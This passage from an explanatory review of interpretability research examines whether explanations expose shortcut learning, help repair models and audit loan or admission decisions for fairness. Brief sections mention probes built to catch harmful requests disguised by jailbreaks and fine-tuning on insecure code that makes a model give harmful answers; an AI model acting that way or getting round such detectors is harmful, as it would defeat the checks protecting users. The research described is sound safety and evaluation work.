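When the tag is in the picture, all four methods mark it to some extent, and Guided Backpropagation marks it best. But the last column shows that they also mark it for models that don't use it. With plain gradients on dogs, the sound model's map was closer to the ideal "tag only" map (0.76) than the shortcut model's was (0.71). Guided Backpropagation had failed the earlier check in which researchers randomize a model's weights, which may explain its high scores here. A method that outlines conspicuous objects regardless of the model will also outline a conspicuous tag. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the reviewer knows what a sound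 model's map would look like.

The blurred background was a problem even when the researchers knew about it. K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 for all methods and datasets.

### Do the cause-for-concern scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM column that heat maps do not alert a reviewer to an unknown tag. The conclusion follows for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for the two models look fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75). The other three methods score only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on the researchers' own scale. So these methods produced different heat maps for the shortcut model and the sound model, even on images without the tag.

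That still doesn't help the engineer, who has one model and no sound version to compare it with. She has to notice that something is wrong from a heat map of an untagged knee. The scores also lack a baseline, because the study doesn't report how much heat maps differ between two sound models trained from different random starting weights. Those maps might differ just as much. Low CCM scores therefore can't show whether the maps contain a sign of the shortcut.

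The other kinds of explanation depended even more clearly on what the reviewer already knew. When the researchers chose the tag or the stripes as a concept, the concept scores indicated that the model relied on it, but this didn't work for the blur. When they used only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test found no difference between the sound and shortcut models. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed for the stripes and blur.

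Ranking training examples by influence had a similar weakness. If a reviewer happened to pick a tagged X-ray, many of the top-ranked training images also had tags, which was a useful clue. But the researchers also computed a standard quality score, the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image. This score went up for shortcut models, so someone who used it to check the model would have become more confident in a defective one.

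### What 200 people did with the explanations

The direct evidence about unknown shortcuts comes from the second half of the 2022 study, in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as the quality testers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly told some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw heat maps, concept scores, influential training examples or only the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

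| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: sound model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the shortcut model conclusively. Among informed participants, only those with concept scores rejected it. Concept scores let a reviewer test a suspicion most directly, because one of the scores can be for the suspected signal.

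"Ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary of the results for uninformed participants, though. They rated the shortcut model 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps or concept scores, while their rating of the sound model stayed at 4. The researchers mark these lower ratings as statistically significant. Influential training examples lowered both models' ratings equally, so they seem only to have made people more doubtful in general.

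A median of 3 means that at least half of the participants were neutral or would have recommended the model. A company that approves models unless a reviewer objects would have approved this one after many of these reviews, despite the shortcut. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, so the change from 4 to 3 could reflect a large or small shift in opinion.

### Signs that only a classifier can read

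Perhaps the explanations do contain signs of a shortcut and people overlook them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the user with a classifier. They used images of simple computer-drawn shapes and added a small square, a stripe or random noise to one class. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labeled "shortcut" or "sound", and tested whether it could label explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

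| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heat maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier did well even on heat maps where the researchers saw no sign of the shortcut. For three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on heat maps of images that belonged to other classes and did not contain the signal. This provides the baseline that the CCM scores lacked. The classifier had to sort models it had never seen, each with its own random starting weights, so the differences can't all have come from random variation in training. At least for these simple images, a shortcut changes a model's heat maps systematically.

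Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence about unknown shortcuts, but their classifier was trained on 70 labeled models with the same shortcut it was later tested on. An engineer auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such labeled examples. In a harder test, researchers would train the classifier on square and stripe shortcuts, then check whether it can detect noise shortcuts. If it can, developers might be able to build an automatic detector by planting many known shortcuts in models and training a classifier on them.

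The same study criticizes the cause-for-concern measure for failing to distinguish noise from ideal explanations, which would make it useless. In a toy task, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.996, and ideal heat maps, which mark the stripe for one model and not for the other, scored 0.991. However, Adebayo and colleagues found that pairs of random images scored close to zero. The two groups must have scaled or compared the images differently, so the criticism may not apply to the X-ray results.

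### Looking for patterns across many explanations

A reviewer who looks at heat maps one by one can easily be reassured, because many images don't contain the shortcut and their maps look fine. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps of a whole dataset. One common version takes each heat map $h_i$, finds the maps closest to it and gives each of those pairs the similarity

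$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get a zero. A clustering algorithm then divides the maps into groups, and a person looks at examples from each. Ideally, each group corresponds to one way in which the model reaches its decision. In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red, and their heat maps formed one group for color and another for shape.

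Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to nine datasets. Although they knew the shortcut in each and tried several network layers, settings and clustering algorithms, they got no usable groups for four datasets, including the tissue images on which the network had scored 99.0%. For some of the others they succeeded only after a long search, and they doubt that a practitioner who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated it. Knowing the shortcut helps a researcher interpret the result and decide when to stop adjusting the settings.

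They also used a counterfactual explainer, which edits an image just enough to change the model's prediction and may suit uninformed reviewers better. One of their networks had to recognize smiles and relied on a watermark that was bolder on most smiling faces. To change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the explainer sometimes made the watermark bolder and left the mouth alone. A reviewer who has never thought about watermarks can see that the person still isn't smiling, then compare the two pictures to find what changed. The share of edits that change the image's true class also gives a rough measure of how far the model can be trusted.

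In the experiment, a second network trained on balanced data did the reviewing in place of a human expert. Delzer and Bender wanted the reviews so that they could repair the models. For tissue images, the reviewer would need to be a pathologist, and the edits would have to look realistic enough for a pathologist to judge.

### Coughs and laughter

The same problem occurs with audio. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added a cough to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for recognizing happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which a developer could easily have mistaken for progress.

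To explain a prediction, the researchers silenced different parts of the recording about 3,000 times and fitted a simpler model to predict the classifier's output from which tenths of a second were silenced. The resulting importance scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. The researchers conclude that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but they didn't test this with any such developer. In their example, a classifier trained without the coughs also gave the cough some importance. A reviewer who saw only that explanation might have raised a false alarm, as with the tags on the X-rays.

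In a newer study, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), the reviewer doesn't have to listen to explanations one at a time. The researchers chose sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter, and trained classifiers on data where the two always coincided. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on clips without the second sound. For liquids, where the second sound was a woman's voice, recall (averaged over liquid clips and all others) fell from 0.847 to 0.579. By this test, four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, all except the one trained on dogs with ticking clocks.

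Their system explains a classifier in three steps:

1. It keeps only the most important 10% of each clip and silences the rest.
2. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what remains.
3. A language model merges the descriptions of 30 clips per class into recurring concepts, and the system keeps those that come up for at least three of the six.

Nobody tells the system which sounds to look for. It produced "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, it produced only "continuous sound". For dogs, it did not mention a clock.

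The researchers report no false alarms, but they knew what they were looking for. For an unflawed classifier, they counted the result as correct if the listed concepts included the right sound, whatever else was on the list. The list for the unflawed applause classifier was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". A reviewer who didn't know the answer would probably find "beep" at least as suspicious as "continuous sound". The beeps may have come from music that the system had cut off abruptly.

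Comparing the explanations with captions of whole clips would also be useful. Every applause clip in the contaminated data contained laughter, so a developer might have noticed the pattern by captioning the recordings, without explaining the classifier. The case of the dogs and clocks is the only evidence that the explanations do more than describe the data, because the system correctly left out the clocks even though they were in the data.

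None of these three newer studies tested people who were unaware of the shortcut. The 2026 audio system comes closest, since it proposes concepts without a hint, but the researchers who judged the concepts knew the answers.

### Checking a model when there is a suspicion

A reviewer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it with the spurious score, which requires only the model's outputs, so they usually don't need to begin with an explanation.

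1. *Add the signal.* Take images that the model does not assign to the suspected class, add the tag, and count how many switch to that class. Then remove the tag from images that have it. As a control, add an unrelated mark of the same size, because any unfamiliar object may disturb the model.
2. *If nobody can edit the signal, separate it from the label.* A reviewer can't paste a different scanner into an X-ray, but can collect images where the scanner and the diagnosis don't match in the usual way. Accuracy should be reported for each combination. With 100 images per combination, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, whereas the two images per rare combination in the tissue study's held-out set were far too few.
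3. *Use an explanation to fill gaps.* Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the suspected signal, and explaining the output for the class it is tied to. With concept scores, the reviewer should test the signal as a concept against that class. With training examples, the reviewer should start from an image that has the signal and see whether the top-ranked examples have it too.
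4. *Compare with a sound model.* If possible, train one on data without the signal and produce the same explanations for it. Otherwise the reviewer can't tell a shortcut from a conspicuous object that the method would mark anyway.

If an explanation conflicts with the result of editing the image, the edit is better evidence. If adding the tag never changes the model's answer, the model is not relying on the tag in those images, even if the heat map highlights it.

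### Checking a model when there is none

A reviewer who doesn't yet suspect a particular shortcut can start by comparing the labels with everything known about the data's origin, such as the hospital, the device, the date and any text in the image. Anything strongly associated with the labels is a candidate shortcut, and an expert in the field can say whether it has a real connection to the task. This check doesn't require an explanation of the model, and it would have caught both the tissue tints and the hospital tags.

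Explanations are useful for suggesting further candidate shortcuts. Grouped heat maps, recurring captions and counterfactual edits are more promising than single heat maps, because the reviewer doesn't have to pick the right image or name the right concept in advance. To show whether the explanations help, a second reviewer should search the raw data without them for the same length of time. Every candidate then goes through the tests above.

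It is also worth finding out how good the reviewers are. A developer can plant shortcuts in some copies of the model, mix them with sound copies and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. At least one shortcut should be hard to see, like the blurred background. The results give a hit rate $h$ and a false alarm rate $f$. If a share $\pi$ of such models have a shortcut, the chance that a model has one after passing the review is

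$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{(1-h)\pi}{(1-h)\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that 20% of models rely on a shortcut, and that reviewers flag 40% of those and 20% of the sound ones. A model that passes review still has a 16% chance of relying on a shortcut, compared with 20% before review.

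## Testing whether explanations help a model work on new data

A cancer model that relies on a hospital's tint will still fail at other hospitals after a reviewer discovers the problem. Some researchers claim that explanations can also help developers repair the model. If so, the repaired model should do better under distribution shift, and so should a detector built from the model's internal features. To test this, an experimenter compares accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy that developers can reach without any explanation.

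### What a repair has to beat

With two diagnoses and two hospitals, the tissue images fall into four groups. If $A_g$ is the model's accuracy in group $g$, the two figures to report are

$$\text{average group accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g .$$

A model that relies only on the tint gets every example right in two groups and every example wrong in the other two, so its average group accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Both figures are needed because a repair can raise the average while lowering accuracy in the worst group. In the 2026 study by Delzer and Bender, one repair of a hair-color classifier raised the average from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

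That repair was *last-layer retraining* (also called deep feature reweighting), which uses no explanation. It assumes that the network has learned both the valid feature and the shortcut, but that its final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The developer freezes the rest of the network and retrains the final layer on a set with an equal number of examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not seen before.

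Another standard repair, *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization), trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups where it performs badly. It needs strong limits on the size of the network's parameters. Otherwise a large network can memorize the few examples in a rare group and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

Both repairs require group labels, so someone has to know what the shortcut is and mark the examples that contain it. A repair based on an explanation could improve on these repairs by reaching higher accuracy with the same labels or by working without labels. An experimenter who gives one repair more labels or data than another can't tell whether the explanation caused any difference in results.

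### Penalizing the wrong reasons

The oldest of these approaches puts the explanation into the training itself. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross and colleagues (2017) had a person mark the parts of each input that should not matter, such as the corner of a scan with a hospital tag. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(M_i \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2,$$

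where $M_i$ is 1 if the person marked pixel $i$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The derivative is a gradient-based attribution score, so the model pays a penalty whenever a small change to a marked pixel would change its output. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. Rieger and colleagues (2020) likewise penalized attribution to features that people considered irrelevant.

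Nobody can draw a box around a tint, though, because it covers the whole image. A newer method, RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), therefore penalizes a direction in the network's activations. In one version, the developer takes images of a single class, labels each with $q = 1$ if it has the shortcut and $q = 0$ if not, and computes

$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a, q)}{\text{var}(q)},$$

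where $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer. Using a single class keeps the diagnosis itself out of $v$. Further training then adds the penalty $(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v)^2$, which is large when moving the activation along $v$ would change the output $f$.

### A comparison of five repairs

Delzer and Bender applied RR-ClArC, the two standard repairs and two other explanation-based repairs to the same flawed image classifiers.

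One of the others, P-ClArC, uses the same direction $v$ but removes it. It inserts a step that replaces each activation $a$ with

$$(I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. After this step, all images look alike to the later layers as far as the shortcut is concerned. If the valid feature lies partly along $v$, some of that is lost too.

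The other method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, reuses counterfactual edits such as the photographs with a bolder watermark. A teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the edited image goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". The developer then trains the classifier further on the enlarged dataset. This method doesn't need group labels.

The table gives average group accuracy, followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last column is the mean over all nine datasets. The methods that need group labels received the correct labels.

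| Repair | Tissue images | Follicles | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.5 / 48.1 | 64.7 / 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.2 / 23.0 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 68.8 / 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.6 / 53.9 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 71.3 / 48.4 |
| P-ClArC (remove direction) | 72.1 / 62.6 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 75.2 / 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC (penalize direction) | 81.3 / 68.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 78.9 / 60.5 |
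| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7 / 45.9 | 83.9 / 66.7 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

All three explanation-based repairs had higher average group accuracy overall than the two standard ones. RR-ClArC's result is the most informative because it used the same group labels as last-layer retraining and Group DRO but achieved higher accuracy.

However, the test conditions were unfavorable to last-layer retraining. In eight of the nine datasets, the rarest group had only eight training images, so the balanced set contained 32 images. The network had already trained on these images and usually classified every one correctly, which left almost no error for the retraining to correct. Delzer and Bender deliberately reused training images because setting aside new ones would have given one method more data than the others, but they warn that this probably weakened last-layer retraining.

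The follicle data, where the shortcut arose naturally, allowed 93 images per group. On this data, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy was within about a point of the best. The test set has only about 150 images, so a few images could easily account for these small differences. But the explanation-based repairs no longer have a large advantage, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from the shortage of data.

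In this study, counterfactual distillation also retrained only the final layer, so its lead over last-layer retraining must come from the additional images and their labels. The teacher that supplied those labels was a network trained on balanced data. A developer who had such data could retrain the final layer on it directly, but the study doesn't include that comparison. If the teacher were human, an expert would have to judge four edited images for each of the 1,000 originals, and might achieve as much by labeling images from a third hospital. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that the study cites for this method, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

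The accuracy figures for the other repairs also depend on correct labels for the shortcut. When the researchers took the labels from grouped heat maps instead, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unrepaired model's 72.5%. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because most validation sets had only two images from each rare group.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

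Group labels can't be used if the data contains no exceptions. If every cancer image comes from one hospital and every healthy image from another, there are no rare groups to balance or give more weight. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this case called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It requires a classifier built on a language model and SAEs trained on that model's activations.

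1. *Find the features that matter.* For each feature, the method estimates how much the classifier's error on its training data would change if the feature were switched off:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x).$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation on the text $x$, and $m$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the method approximates the effects from gradients.

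2. *Judge each feature.* A person looks at the texts that activate the feature most and at the words it makes more or less likely, then decides whether it has anything to do with the task.

3. *Switch off the irrelevant ones.* The method sets their activations to zero and leaves the rest of the model alone.

4. *Retrain if necessary.* Switching features off can damage the classifier's grasp of the real task, so the developer may train it further on the original data.

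The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could separate the professions perfectly using gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only gender would label 50% of the test biographies correctly, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

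The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Step 1 found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
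|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier was mostly detecting gender. SHIFT nearly eliminated this without any labeled examples of male nurses or female professors. The final retraining used the same male professors and female nurses as the original training, but the classifier did not go back to using gender. The concept bottleneck also helped without labeled male nurses or female professors, but less than SHIFT did. It gives the classifier only measures of how close each text is to a list of chosen concepts.

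The researchers also tested whether human judgment improved the choice of features. They used the labels of the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for the gender signal, and switched those off instead. Profession accuracy was the same (88.5%), but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when people chose the features. Repeating the experiment with individual neurons failed because the researchers couldn't interpret them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the neurons, accuracy for the worst group was only 41.5%.

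This is the best evidence so far that reading an explanation can make a model work on new data, but it comes from one shortcut in one very small model. SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance, but the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. As in the studies of hidden hospital tags, nobody who was unaware of the shortcut took part.

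The last row of the table also shows why a developer who can collect balanced data should do so. In an online discussion in 2025, Marks acknowledged that an even simpler repair, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also works well. He accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and that this made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed with more complicated shortcuts.

He still defends the idea for shortcuts that nobody can delete from the text or separate by collecting more data. His example is a model whose answers might be its best estimate of what is correct or its best estimate of what people believe is correct. If the people grading the answers can't tell the difference, no labeled examples can separate the two. Another participant doubted that this would come up much in practice, since a developer willing to do so much work to interpret a model could create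 the data instead. The biographies can't settle this disagreement because balanced data was available for them. An experiment that could settle it would need a shortcut that is hard to remove from the data, and correct answers that the experimenter knows and the developer doesn't.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) moved the removal into training, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and it can teach a language model more than the developer intended. For instance, training on insecure computer code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers first identified directions in the activations that stood for unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they removed each direction $v$ from the activation $h$,

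$$h' = h - vv^\top h,$$

so that the model had to learn the task without it. They reported about a tenfold reduction in harmful answers without changing the training data. Like SHIFT, the method is meant for developers who have no examples from the new setting.

### Detectors built on SAE features

Developers also use a language model's activations to detect, for example, whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. The detector is usually a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each number in the activation a weight and is often fitted with logistic regression. It can pick up accidental patterns in its training data and then fail on new data.

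SAE features seemed to offer a solution. If each feature stands for a concept, a probe that can use only a few of them should have fewer accidental patterns to choose from. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They built the SAE probes as follows:

1. Run the language model (Gemma-2-9B in the main experiments) on each text and record its activation at the last token.
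2. Convert the activation into SAE features.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between "yes" and "no" examples.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those features.

The competitors used the activations directly. They were logistic regression and four other standard methods, including small neural networks and nearest-neighbor matching.

The researchers compared SAE probes with baselines in a way worth copying. With many SAEs and many settings, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on some test set by luck. So they imagined a developer who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether the developer's test results improve when SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the developer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance went down slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced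 data either. When some training labels were wrong, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no meaningful improvement.

Plain logistic regression generalized better overall than SAE probes on eight tasks with shifted test examples, even though distribution shift should have given SAE probes their best chance. In some tasks, the researchers changed the language of the text, and in others they altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

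Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion in 2025 on a task of more practical importance. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Linear probes performed very well, and SAE probes did worse. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs, citing this result and failures by other groups.

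SAEs did help the team in one way, by revealing accidental patterns in the training data through the features in the SAE probes. The researchers then removed these patterns. The linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But the team thinks it could have found the patterns without SAEs, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could identify such patterns about as well. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

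### Do the failures count against explanations?

Marks objects that these experiments don't test interpretability, because nobody reads the features in an ordinary SAE probe. The probe is restricted to a few features, and even a perfect SAE might not make it generalize better. He thinks the test is fair if a person uses their understanding of the features to decide which ones the probe may use, as in SHIFT. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs ought to be useful for detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap between SAE probes and linear probes suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

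The results are strong evidence against using SAE probes as detectors, which is what a developer needs to know. They are weaker evidence about what happens when somebody acts on an explanation, because nobody did so in the experiments.

One small experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to what Marks asks for. They took three tasks on which SAE probes had performed poorly under the shift and kept the eight strongest features for each. They had one language model describe the features in words, then told another, OpenAI's o1, how the test data would differ and asked it to rank the features by relevance. For a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last.

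Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. On the third task, classifying whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Judging the features therefore helped on two of the three tasks, but o1 was told in advance what the shift would be. Eight features and three tasks are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

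The SAEs may be part of the problem. The DeepMind team couldn't tell whether the language model has no single concept of harmful intent, or has one that the SAE missed. Researchers can measure how much an SAE misses by testing it on artificial data, where they know every true feature. When Korznikov and colleagues did this in 2026, SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. If SAEs trained on language models miss a similar share, a person who switches off every suspicious feature may leave most of a shortcut in place. SHIFT also doesn't change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

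SAE features have sometimes worked better than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which the features were better at preventing a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labeled data was scarce. The DeepMind team regards such cases as niche because a regular expression is the kind of simple concept that an SAE captures easily.

### Predicting failures before they happen

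In their 2026 position paper, Lee and colleagues argue that a good enough interpretation could let developers predict how a model will behave on data unlike any it was trained on, and decide which tests to write.

They illustrate this with the translation model that may choose masculine Spanish words for doctors. Suppose nobody has thought of gender bias in translation, and the data contain no female doctors. A researcher looks inside the model and finds the directions for "doctor" and "male" are entangled. This suggests the model will make mistakes about female doctors, so the researcher writes sentences about them and checks the translations. If the mistakes appear, the interpretation has passed a real test, because it could have been wrong.

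Lee and colleagues acknowledge that current methods are far from meeting the conditions the argument depends on. They want claims about a model's inner workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. SAEs get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. Linear probes do slightly better because they pass on reproducibility. Concept bottlenecks pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction, and attention weights fail on all three.

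The most serious difficulty is that a feature's meaning can change under distribution shift. Lee and colleagues cite a case where researchers trained an SAE on chat conversations and found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer who uses such a feature to predict a model's behavior on new data assumes that the feature's meaning hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues also point out that "entangled" can be measured in several ways, such as the angle between two sets of directions or the distance between them. Each measure leads to different predictions about failures, and they don't choose one.

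The experiments give this claim limited support. SHIFT comes closest to a successful prediction. The researchers judged the features by looking at general text from the internet and predicted, in effect, that the classifier would do better without 55 of them. They were right on a kind of biography absent from its training data, but they knew which kind was missing. In the CHIVE experiments, the predictors had no such hint, and tools that read activations did not improve predictions about edited prompts.

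To test the claim directly, an experimenter could give one group of researchers the model's internals and ask them to list the kinds of input the model will fail on, before anyone collects new data. A second group would make its own list from the training data and the model's outputs. The experimenter would then collect inputs of every kind on either list, and count how many predicted failures occurred and how many failures each group missed. To support the claim, the interpretation would have to help the first group predict failures that a simple table of hospitals and diagnoses can't reveal.

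## Auditing decisions for discrimination

A model can work well on new data and still treat people unfairly. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's loan model discriminates against an ethnic group. Ethnicity, like sex or age, is a protected attribute, meaning that decisions may not lawfully or ethically depend on it. The regulator might be asking whether the group gets fewer loans, whether the model makes more mistakes about its members, or whether the model uses ethnicity at all. These questions can have different answers for the same model, so an auditor has to choose among them before looking at any explanation.

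### What the auditor can ask

*Unequal outcomes.* Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the model approves a loan, and let $G$ be the applicant's group. The model satisfies *demographic parity* if

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = A) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = B).$$

To check this, an auditor needs only the model's decisions and each applicant's group.

*Unequal error rates.* Let $Y = 1$ mean that the applicant would repay. Creditworthy applicants in both groups face the same risk of a wrongful rejection if

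$$P(\hat{Y} = 0 \mid Y = 1, G = A) = P(\hat{Y} = 0 \mid Y = 1, G = B).$$

Researchers call this *equal opportunity*, or *equalized odds* if the error rates also match among people who would default. To check either one, the auditor must know who would repay as well as whom the bank approved. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it rejects would have repaid, unless it randomly approves some applicants it would otherwise reject.

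*Use of the protected attribute.* If $x$ stands for everything else in the application, the model $f$ makes no direct use of the group when

$$f(x, A) = f(x, B) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

An auditor who can query the model can change the applicant's group in an application and check whether the model's decision changes. This is harder when the application is free text, because there is no single field to edit and a name, a college or a hobby may reveal the group.

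With the right additional data, an auditor can answer all of these questions from the model's outputs. An explanation may still help show which features cause a gap between groups, so that somebody can judge whether the bank has a good reason to use them.

### A fair-looking model with unequal results

Suppose a bank's model decides on applicants based only on where they live, approving everyone in the north of a city and rejecting everyone in the south. If 80% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B live in the north, those are also the two groups' approval rates. But changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, so a feature attribution method that measures the effect of such changes gives group membership a score of zero.

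Even if postcode predicts repayment, as the bank might argue, the model can reject creditworthy applicants at very different rates in the two groups. Suppose 90% of applicants in the north would repay and 30% in the south, regardless of group. Then 780 people in group A would repay, and the model rejects 60 of them (8%). In group B, 420 people would repay, and the model rejects 240 of them (57%). A creditworthy applicant from group B is about seven times as likely to be rejected, even though the model doesn't use ethnicity.

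Postcode is a proxy here, meaning it carries information about the protected attribute. The attribution correctly shows that the decisions depend entirely on postcode, but a reader can see the problem only by knowing who lives in each postcode, information that comes from the census rather than the model.

Even a model that made no errors, approving exactly the people who would repay, would approve 78% of group A and 42% of group B. To equalize these rates, the bank would have to reject creditworthy people from group A or lend to people from group B who would default. When repayment rates differ between groups, the regulator cannot determine from any explanation which kind of equality to require.

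A model can also treat people more equally because it uses the protected attribute. Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who will graduate. Each group has 100 applicants, 25 at each of four levels of ability (55, 65, 75 and 85), and those with ability above 70 will graduate. Applicants in group A can pay for coaching and retake the admission test, which adds 10 points to their scores.

| Rule | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Future graduates rejected |
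|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 80 for everyone | 50 | 25 | 25, all from B |
| At least 80 for A, at least 70 for B | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A score of 75 predicts failure for someone in group A and success for someone in group B, so the college can't interpret the score correctly without knowing the group. An auditor who only checked whether the group had any influence on decisions would pass the rule that rejects 25 qualified people and flag the one that makes no mistakes. A law that forbids any use of the attribute might likewise allow the first rule and prohibit the second.

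### What researchers have claimed

Researchers who write about explanations often confuse these questions. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles that link explanations with fairness and sorts their claims into seven types. Some articles claim that explanations help people measure unfairness, find its sources or correct it. Others claim that explanations help people judge whether a model is fair, or that explanations make people see the model as fairer. The broadest claims don't specify what kind of fairness they mean or for whom.

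Several of the articles treat a low attribution score for a protected attribute as evidence of fairness, and at least one treats it as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues object that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equality between groups, as the college and bank examples show. They add that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP don't account for correlations between features, such as those that make a postcode a proxy for a protected attribute.

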